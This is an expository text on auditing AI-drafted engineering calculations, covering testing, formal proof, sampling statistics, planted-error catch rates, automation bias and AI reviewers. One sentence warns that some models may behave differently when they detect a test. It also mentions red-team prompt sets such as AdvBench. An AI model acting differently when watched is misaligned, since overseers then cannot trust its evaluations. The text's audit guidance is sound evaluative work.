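To find errors that don't stop a program from running, the auditor derives tests from the requirements, preferably before reading the code. For example, Uddin's grading rules mention that a scaffold must have a safety factor of four. An auditor can therefore test that the program permits no more than 1,000 kg on a scaffold that fails at 4,000 kg. A program that wrongly uses a factor of two will permit 2,000 kg and fail the test. If the model writes the tests after writing the code, it may well repeat the same misreading in both.

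*Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) turns a brief for a steel column baseplate into eight pass/fail requirements with numerical limits, such as at most 37 kN of tension on each anchor and at most 1 mm of plate deflection. All eight apply to one named load case, so a baseplate that passes them could still fail under a different load.

The auditor then needs to know how well the tests detect faults. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault into each, for example by changing a plus to a minus, altering a safety factor or deleting a line. It then runs all the tests on each copy. If no test fails on a copy, the tests have missed that fault.

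Suppose the consultancy's program contains the line "e = edge distance + gap", and the tool produces a copy without "+ gap". If the tests use only joints with a gap of zero, they all still pass, and the auditor learns that they could never have found the error in the worked example. A test of a joint with a 10 mm gap would catch it.

A person has to review the changes that the tests don't detect, because some of them make no difference to any result. Mutation testing also can't reveal a missing calculation. If the program never checks whether a bolt could tear through the edge of the plate, the tool has no code for that check to alter.

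### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input a program allows, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement in a formal language of how the output must relate to the input. A person or, increasingly, an AI system then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Finally, a checking program confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. Proof is attractive for AI-written code because the checker accepts or rejects a proof on its steps alone, no matter who wrote it.

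The Lean project (2026), which develops the Lean programming language and proof system, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean. The AI also proved, as testing could not, that compressing any data up to a stated size and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

Relying on a checked proof still means trusting the checker. Lean keeps its kernel, the part that checks proofs, small. Others have written their own versions of the kernel, including two in Rust, so an auditor can run the same proof through several. The auditor should also look for statements that the proof assumes. According to Computer Things, a newsletter on software, most provers let an author mark a statement as true and come back to it later, and leaving such a shortcut in can let incorrect code pass. Faults in the prover itself are much rarer than other causes of errors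 in proved code.

The proof doesn't cover the software around the program. The blog kirancodes.me describes two faults in lean-zip, a compression library proved in Lean. The module that opens archives had no proofs, and it read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the size. The other fault was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program and is assumed correct in every Lean proof.

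A more serious weakness is that the specification may be incomplete. Computer Things gives the example of a function whose name says it adds one to a number, but which subtracts one. The function is "provably correct" if the specification requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

Security software can also pass its proofs and still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for proof. One routine, for an encryption scheme called FrodoKEM, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof obligation passed, as did the tests for the smallest version. Only known-answer tests of the larger versions exposed the mistake, by comparing their outputs with published correct values.

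*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a standard set of coding problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% had a proof that tied the program to a property defined in the specification. The other programs may be correct, but their proofs mostly established weaker properties, such as that the program eventually stops. An auditor who saw "verified" in a report would probably assume that more had been proved.

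Auditors can test a specification much as they would a test suite. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes altering correct outputs and measuring what share of the altered outputs the specification rejects. The method revealed gaps in a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled strong. It depends on choosing alterations that resemble the mistakes people and models make.

The consultancy could prove the fin-plate program correct, but the proof would help less than it might seem. Eurocode 3 is written in prose, so somebody would have to translate its clauses into formal statements. If the translation defined e as the distance from the end of the beam to the bolts, the checker would still accept the proof, and the program would make the same error on every joint with a gap. A competent engineer would have to compare the translation with Eurocode 3 line by line, and a few joints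 worked by hand would serve as known-answer tests.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Each of these checks compares a piece of work with stated requirements. *Intent Formalization* observes that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Structural engineers leave many requirements unstated. For example, a joint can pass every strength check even though its bolts are too close to a flange for the erector to get a spanner onto them.

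The faulty moment connection reported in The Structural Engineer joined a beam to the web of a column, the thin plate between its two flanges. A web bends easily when a beam pulls on it from the side, so such a joint may be far more flexible than the designer assumed. If the brief for the calculation lists only the strength of the bolts and welds, the joint can pass both the calculation and an independent recalculation, so someone has to know that the brief should also include stiffness.

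Reading the finished work more closely doesn't solve this. The University of York argues, in its guidance on generative AI and safety, that nobody can judge the quality of some safety work from the result alone. The auditor can extend the list using published CROSS reports, many of which describe a requirement that somebody overlooked. The auditor can also ask the designer, the fabricator and the erector separately what the joint has to do, and add any requirement that only one of them mentions. A requirement that none of them thinks of will stay unchecked.

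## How many cases to check, and what the numbers prove

An auditor may have time to recalculate only a few hundred of the consultancy's 4,000 connections, so they estimate the error rate of the rest from that sample. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in its assumptions, which AI-drafted work often violates.

### A sample with no errors

Suppose the auditor picks n calculations at random and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the true error rate is p, each calculation is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

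p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an auditor checks a random sample of n cases and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the chance of finding no errors would have been less than 5%. For large samples the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives the bound at 99% confidence.

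| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed, 95% confidence | Clean cases needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A spot check of 20 calculations that finds no errors rules out only error rates above 14%, which would mean more than 500 faulty calculations a year.

The 95% means that if the method is used in many audits, the true rate will lie above the calculated bound in at most one in twenty of them. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the same bound for software that detects AI-written text. It warns that the 95% is neither the probability that a particular rate is low nor a prediction that the next sample will be clean.

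The formula also assumes an unlimited number of calculations. To rule out four or more faulty calculations among exactly 4,000, the auditor needs only about 2,100 clean ones, because by then they will have checked more than half of the total. They need 2,995 if the claim also covers drafts the assistant will write next year.

The auditor must choose n before starting. Someone who checks in batches and stops as soon as the total looks good will report too low a bound. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a related problem with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operating company had volunteered to show the regulator that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, with 99% confidence, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If a failure occurs partway, fixing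 the fault and running the same test again is not enough, because even unrepaired software would eventually pass if it could retake the test often enough.

Under Littlewood and Wright's rule, a failure still counts after the software is repaired. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software has to handle 5,635 more without failing, but 2,033 are enough if it came at the very end of the test. The consultancy would be in a similar position if the auditor found a faulty draft, the engineers reworded the prompt and the auditor drew a fresh sample. Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair doesn't introduce new faults, which is optimistic when the repair is a new prompt that affects every later draft.

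### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

The number of error-free cases needed is inversely proportional to the error rate being ruled out. At 4,000 calculations a year, the consultancy would need about seven and a half years of error-free drafts to show an error rate below one in 10,000.

A short test can miss a rare fault. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 would pass the whole set 59% of the time. At a rate of one in 100, it would pass only 0.5% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a 1% rate but almost none against a 0.1% rate.

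Aviation needs far lower failure rates than that. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If ten copies of a system that just met this limit ran continuously, the expected wait for a single failure would be about 114,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that an observer with no prior opinion of a program who sees it run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running for that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, 2,995 clean calculations give roughly an even chance that the next 2,995 will also be clean.

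To be more confident than that, the observer needs other evidence, such as the track record of the method that produced the program. Littlewood and Strigini found that this adds less than people expect. If a method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one a one in twelve chance of failing.

The consultancy can estimate how often errors survive checking by measuring a modest error rate for its drafts and a modest miss rate for an independent recheck, each from a few hundred cases, and multiplying them. It doesn't have to prove a tiny error rate for the drafts alone. The product is valid only if the recheck doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the assistant. Butler and Finelli reject this assumption for separately written programs at the reliability aircraft need, because no feasible experiment could confirm it.

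### Six errors in 400

Suppose the auditor samples 400 of the consultancy's signed calculations and finds six with unsafe errors, where the calculation passes a joint that fails the design code. A single error would have been enough to refute the consultancy's claim that every calculation complies, but the auditor can still use the sample to estimate what share of the calculations have unsafe errors.

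Six unsafe calculations in 400 is 1.5%, or 60 of the 4,000 done in a year. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.55% to 3.2%, or from about 22 to about 130 unsafe calculations a year. At the lower rate, the auditor would find six or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate they would find six or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

### Correcting for errors that the checker misses

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the conditions that must hold before anyone applies this kind of arithmetic to software. One is that the tester detects every failure and raises no false alarms. The engineer who rechecks joints for the auditor will not meet this condition, so the auditor measures how many errors the engineer catches.

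To estimate how many errors the checker misses, the auditor takes 50 calculations known to be sound, plants one mistake in each and mixes them unmarked into the checker's pile. The auditor has to keep a list of these seeded errors and remove them all afterwards so that nobody builds from a faulty calculation. Suppose the checker catches 40 of the 50, or 80%. If the checker also catches 80% of the real errors, the six found in the sample imply that it contains about 7.5. The estimated error rate is then 1.5% / 0.8, or about 1.9%, which is about 75 of the 4,000 calculations.

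Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the general form of this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for cases where an AI model does the checking:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

When errors are rare, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimated error rate. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of sound calculations, the estimate would drop from 1.9% to about 0.6%, because most of the six flagged calculations would be sound. A second engineer should therefore confirm each flagged error before the auditor counts it.

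The 80% is also only an estimate. Forty out of 50 is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere between about 66% and 90%. Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to that of the main sample. With no false alarms, the variance of the corrected rate r is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + r² × c(1 − c)/m] / c²

where f is the flagged rate in a sample of n, and c is the catch rate on m seeded errors. The method also makes a small adjustment for low counts, which shifts the interval upwards. The last three rows of the table use the adjusted method.

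| What the auditor knows about the checker | Estimate | 95% interval | Unsafe calculations in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed to catch everything | 1.5% | 0.55%–3.2% | 22–130 |
| Catches exactly 80% | 1.9% | 0.8%–4.1% | 30–165 |
| Caught 40 of 50 seeded errors | 1.9% | 0.8%–4.3% | 32–172 |
| Caught 8 of 10 seeded errors | 1.9% | 0.9%–4.9% | 37–197 |

Using 50 seeded errors widens the interval only slightly, because the auditor found just six real errors and sampling variation affects the width much more. Ten seeded errors are clearly too few.

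As the sample grows, uncertainty about the catch rate starts to matter more than sampling error. If the checker went through all 4,000 calculations and flagged 60, not knowing the exact catch rate would still leave the true number of errors anywhere from about 67 to 91. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the same point about medical surveys, where testing more people never shrinks the interval to zero. Once the catch rate is the main source of uncertainty, the auditor should plant more errors instead of checking more calculations.

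The correction fails if the checker flags nothing, since zero divided by the catch rate is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with an AI judge that screened the work of automated transaction agents and reported no defects in one batch. The auditor can instead divide the upper bound by the catch rate. For 400 calculations with nothing flagged, the bound of 0.75% becomes 0.93% if the checker catches 80% of errors, and 3.7% if it catches 20%.

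A more serious problem is that the planted errors may be easier to spot than the real ones. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) gives the example of measuring an antibody test's catch rate on hospital patients, whose disease is on average more severe than other infected people's. Similarly, an auditor who plants misplaced decimal points will overstate how well the checker notices a missing 10 mm gap. If the checker catches only 40% of real errors, the estimate based on the six found rises from 75 unsafe calculations a year to 150.

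The best errors to plant are copies of mistakes the assistant has made. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying a catch rate measured on one model's errors to another model's errors without justification, so the auditor should repeat the exercise when the consultancy's supplier changes the model.

### Sampling by consequence

Most checks in a purely random sample fall on ordinary connections. Suppose 200 of the consultancy's 4,000 connections hold up columns or long-span beams, where one failure could bring down several floors. A random sample of 400 would include about 20 of them. Even if all 20 were sound, the auditor could say only that the error rate in this group is below 14%.

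With the same 400 checks, the auditor could recalculate all 200 critical joints and 200 of the 3,800 ordinary joints, chosen at random. This would give a full count of the errors in the critical joints, except for any the checker missed. If all 200 sampled ordinary joints were sound, the error rate among ordinary joints would be below 1.5%. In this method, called stratified sampling, the auditor divides the work into groups, checks a larger share of the more dangerous groups and picks at random within any group that isn't checked in full.

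The auditor must weight the results when combining them. Four errors among the 200 critical joints and two among the 200 ordinary ones still make six in 400, but the estimate for the year falls from 60 to about 42, which is the four errors already found plus 1% of the 3,800 ordinary joints.

Groups can also have different error limits. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical field in a document, and processing documents automatically only if the upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the limit for every field. The consultancy's auditor could likewise set a stricter limit for errors in the choice of load case than for errors in weld length.

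Making several claims at once increases the chance that at least one is wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% allowance among the claims, which requires checking more cases. According to *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), showing that one error rate is below 10% takes 29 cases with no errors, but showing it for ten groups together takes 51 in each group.

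Another option is to check the drafts that look least certain. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a confidence score, from the model itself or a separate AI verifier, to decide which decisions a person should check. The aim is to limit uncaught errors with as few checks as possible. This could be a good way to correct drafts before anyone signs them, but an auditor can't treat the checked drafts as a random sample when estimating the overall error rate. The score may also miss the dangerous cases, because a draft that overlooks a gap may not look uncertain. The auditor should therefore check a random sample as well.

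### Drafts that come from one template

The formulas above treat each calculation as an independent trial. But the consultancy's engineers probably paste their data into a few standard prompts, and a badly worded prompt can cause the same error in every draft that uses it.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of cases in each cluster is m, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different clusters) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If the 400 drafts came from 16 templates with 25 drafts each, and ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the sample would be equivalent to 400/3.4, or about 118, independent cases. Finding no errors would then rule out error rates above about 2.5%, not 0.75%. With ρ at 1, the sample would be equivalent to 16 cases. Kaur describes substituting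 this smaller sample size as a first approximation and prefers a model in which the error rate varies from cluster to cluster.

Before using any formula, the auditor should check where the errors occurred. If all six came from one template with 25 drafts in the sample, that template's error rate is 24%, and the other 375 drafts had no errors. The 1.5% average then describes neither group, and the consultancy should recheck every calculation from that template.

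If the errors are more scattered, the auditor can calculate the interval by resampling whole templates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, did this by drawing a random sample of papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's data together. It also redrew the classifier's catch and false-alarm rates each time. The interval was the middle 95% of the corrected results. This method accounts for shared templates and an uncertain catch rate in one calculation.

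Repeated runs of the same question also form a cluster. Kaur cites the published safety results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which answered each of 328 prompts five times. Anthropic reported that four prompts had led to a harmful answer, which puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. Readers can't calculate from this how often a single answer was harmful, although users receive single answers. Similarly, an auditor who had the assistant draft 80 joints five times each would have 400 drafts but only 80 joints.

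### What breaks the inference

A model may have seen a test case and its answer in its training data. If the auditor tests the assistant on worked examples from a published design guide, some correct answers may come from memory, and the measured error rate will then be lower than the error rate on new joints. The consultancy's own recent calculations are safer test cases, as are published examples with changed dimensions.

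The sample must also resemble the work it stands for. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each kind of test case to come up as often in testing as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. In that mode the software stops doing its normal job, but its operating records may contain no example because nobody normally enters that combination. A new user whose data included it would see failures despite years of failure-free records. Similarly, a sample of office-building joints with no errors does not establish an upper limit on the error rate for a footbridge, where repeated loading can crack the steel.

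A change of model splits the sample in two. Suppose the supplier replaced the model in October and only 100 of the 400 sampled drafts came after the change. If all 100 are sound, the auditor can say that the new model's error rate is below 3%, but the 300 older drafts add little to that estimate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The consultancy should therefore record the model version on every draft so that the auditor knows which drafts belong together.

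Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so drafts from ordinary work are better evidence than answers to questions the auditor sets.

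## Testing whether the reviewers would catch an error

An engineer read and signed all 400 calculations in the auditor's sample, but six were unsafe. Most rules about AI in safety-related work likewise allow AI to write the draft as long as a qualified person reviews it. Review only helps if the reviewer would notice a wrong draft and has the power to stop it, so the auditor has to test the review as well as the drafts.

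### Two reviews that failed

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, case 24-2 of the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), concerns an environmental engineer called Engineer A. A client hired Engineer A to write a report on a newly recognised groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but little confidence as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review their drafts had recently retired, so Engineer A had AI software draft the report. For the plans and specifications, Engineer A used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and that they had never tried.

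Engineer A checked the report thoroughly. They compared key facts with journal articles, ran phrases through a search engine to make sure the AI hadn't copied them, and reworded some passages. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review, adjusting a few elements to suit the site. The client was satisfied with the report, though it read as if two people had written it. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

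The board accepted Engineer A's checking of the report, but faulted Engineer A for putting the client's private information into the AI software without permission and for leaving out citations. On the plans, the board held that Engineer A had acted unethically by sealing the documents without maintaining responsible charge, though using an AI tool was not unethical in itself.

Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's active direction of the work from start to finish, which their seal certifies. Under NSPE's definition, reviewing documents after they are prepared, without involvement in the design, does not count. Read literally, this is stricter than any test of how many errors a reviewer catches. If one of the consultancy's engineers first sees a joint in the finished draft, they are not in responsible charge of it, even if they find every mistake. The board compares the AI to an intern.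 The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints, challenge what comes back, and understand it before accepting it. So the auditor should ask who chose the type of connection, the load cases and the stiffness, and look for evidence that somebody made these choices before the assistant started drafting.

The board was less clear about disclosure. It wrote in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure, but it concluded that an engineer has no duty to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

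*Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter of 2 April, concerns a company where nobody reviewed the AI's work. The company made homeopathic products, including some labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected its factory in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025. The company told them that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records so that it would comply with FDA rules. The FDA held that failing to review these documents broke the regulation that makes a manufacturer's quality unit responsible for approving procedures.

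The investigators also found that the company had distributed its products without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the required quality. The company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

A person who carefully read everything the AI had written might have missed that too, because the problem was a document that didn't exist. The safety features missing from Engineer A's plans are similar. Only a reviewer with an independent list of required checks would be likely to notice omissions like these.

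The Purolea case is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem, because the company had many other failings. Investigators found insects and filth in the factory, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. It has since stopped production. The FDA says that if the company resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI output. The letter doesn't specify how thorough that review must be, and a person could clear a document in ten seconds.

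### What the auditor can measure

A signature shows only that somebody signed, so the auditor takes a random sample of calculations and asks to see what the reviewer wrote down at the time, such as which revision of the drawing the dimensions came from, which clauses they looked up and which figures they recalculated. A good record of Engineer A's work would list the articles and searches for the report, but only a few edits for the plans. In a log that only counted changes, those edits might pass for a review, even though Engineer A had missed the errors that mattered.

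The consultancy's software probably logs when an engineer opens a draft and when they sign it. Suppose recalculating a joint from the drawing takes 45 minutes. The 16 drafts that arrive each day would then take 12 hours. If the log shows a typical review time of four minutes, the engineers can't be taking the dimensions from the drawings, whatever the procedure requires. Long times prove less, because an engineer may leave a calculation open over lunch.

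*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta in which an AI model proposed corrections when reviewers commented on a colleague's code. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these proposals, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the proposals only to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer. An auditor would ask whether code authors check the proposals as carefully as the reviewers had, which review times don't measure.

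Records of changes are most useful if the consultancy keeps the assistant's original drafts. Suppose the auditor recalculates the originals of the 400 sampled calculations and finds that 20 were unsafe when they reached the engineers. The engineers corrected 14 of them and signed the other six, so their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 88%. These are real mistakes, so the auditor doesn't have to worry that they are easier to spot than the ones the assistant usually makes. But the count leaves out any error that both the engineers and the auditor missed, so 70% is probably a little too high.

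Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. If the auditor seeded 50 and the engineers caught 35, the interval would narrow to roughly 55% to 82%. The errors are best spread over several weeks of ordinary work, since people who know a test is under way probably read more carefully.

The auditor must also find out whether a reviewer can refuse to sign. If 5% of drafts are unsafe, about 200 unsafe drafts reach the engineers every year, so a log with hardly any corrections or rejections would suggest that the review isn't working. The auditor should follow up several recent rejections to see whether the drawings went out anyway. If an engineer needs the project manager's consent to hold a drawing past its deadline, the engineer can only advise the project manager to reject it.

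### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow the system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews. The developers did some reviews unaided and started others from a GPT-4 review, or from a review they believed was automated that listed every planted issue.

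The developers kept 89% of the points in GPT-4's reviews. They mostly looked at the parts of the code mentioned in the supplied review, whereas developers working unaided commented on widely varying parts. Starting from GPT-4's review increased the number of minor issues they reported but not the number of serious ones. Even the complete review saved them no time, because they still had to check each comment against the code.

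GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would point to more of the right places. The narrowing of attention is harder to attribute to the model's age, because it also occurred with the complete review. If an engineer looks mainly where the AI has pointed, a better AI reviewer reduces the number of missed errors overall but makes the engineer less likely to find the ones that remain.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors of commission. Participants made an identification, received AI advice that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The general public switched to wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so 3.9% of the time. Training may explain the difference, although cadets differ from the public in other ways. The experiment didn't cover errors of omission, which are probably the greater danger for someone reading a finished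 calculation.

The experts in *EduPanel* (2026) checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. The percentages won't transfer to steel connections, but reviewers there probably also miss small errors more often, and the missing 10 mm gap changed the bolt force by only 8%.

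The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI's rating was wrong (21% of cases) than when it was right (17%). Auditors will therefore get a more flattering picture if they ask engineers whether a draft looked doubtful than if they check whether the engineers changed it.

There is still little direct evidence on how reviewers of AI-written technical work behave over a long day. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code, and its own data come from reviewers saying what they would do. The catch rate of the consultancy's own engineers is better evidence about them than any of these experiments.

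### Whether reviewers can keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The paper uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the company adopts them). Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

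The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

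He and colleagues found no decline in the quality measures they had. Reverts, in which a team undoes a change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. They regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held, because reverts miss defects that nobody has found yet. They studied a single company that was keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. The result is also less reassuring for a structural engineer than for a software company, which can quickly undo a bad change.

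The decline in human review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories at 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of the gap.

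If the consultancy used the assistant to take on twice as much work, its engineers would have 32 drafts to review each day. With 12 hours a day between them for reviewing, they would have about 22 minutes per draft instead of 45. They would probably drop the recalculation first, since it takes longest and its absence is hardest to notice in the file. The auditor can look for this in the existing records by comparing catch rates on busy and quiet days. A consultancy that knows how long a proper review takes can also limit how many drafts each engineer may sign per day.

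### AI systems as reviewers

Many software developers already use AI to review code as well as write it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found that only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review. Between 13% and 23% let AI generate review comments without a person in the loop. The interviews suggest that the growing number of code changes may be pushing developers to do this.

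For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and cost about 30 cents a paper, while the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but pooling all the systems' results raised the total to 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

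GPT-5.5 caught those 71 errors with 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right, so the study can't show how much of a human reviewer's time they would waste. An AI model judged which comments matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its judgments.

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest ones. The weakest, which used openly downloadable models, missed most errors even when they were blatant.

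*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to public code, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers weren't told that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments on each change, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

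Detection fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1% in the public code. To find the others, a reviewer had to read other files, know the project or run the program. The consultancy's assistant presents the same difficulty, since nobody can see the missing 10 mm gap by reading the calculation alone.

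AI can also help human reviewers search for errors. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested their own system by writing a paper about research that an AI system had done, planting errors in it and giving eight people an hour each to find them. The four people who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four could also question an AI agent that had access to the full record of the research, and they found an average of 3.5 each. With four people in each group, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The group with the AI agent reported 33 problems in total, of which 14 matched a planted error.

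In another experiment, Queen and colleagues altered 25 of 50 claims from an AI system's research and asked an AI auditor to find them. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of altered claims it found with the share of flagged claims that had been altered, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the record of the research and 0.268 with only the written report. If the consultancy gives an AI reviewer only the finished calculation, the reviewer is in a similar position to the auditor with only the report.

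### Errors that two reviewers share

A common-cause error is a mistake that the maker and the checker both miss for the same reason. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small example in which an AI model reviewed short functions, each containing one planted bug. It found all five textbook bugs on every run. It then reviewed a function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate. On all five runs, the model raised a concern about sorting, overlooked the wrong method and declared the code correct. The five matching reviews would have misled anyone who treated them as strong confirmation.

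Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models existed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, trace this work to an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later researchers explained that some inputs are hard for everybody, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

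Suppose one reviewer misses an error with probability p_A and another with probability p_B. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two reviewers always miss the same errors. The probability that an error gets past both is

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √( p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B) )

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors and the misses are unrelated, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, that share rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points, to 5.5%. Of the consultancy's 200 unsafe drafts a year, two would get past the unrelated pair and 11 would get past the correlated pair.

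Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many independent reviewers a panel of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The design effect that reduced 400 drafts from shared templates to an effective sample of about 118 also applies to reviewers. With ρ at 0.5, two reviewers are worth 1.33 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number of reviewers is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text, not auditing it, but the result suggests that IStructE's rule against checking with the same underlying model solves only part of the problem.

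The effective number describes how much an average of the reviewers' judgments varies. It doesn't determine how often all of them miss the same error, because ρ measures only the correlation between pairs of reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models that give identical results for one or two reviewers but different results for more. In the first, errors vary smoothly in difficulty, while in the second, every reviewer of the same kind misses some of the same errors.

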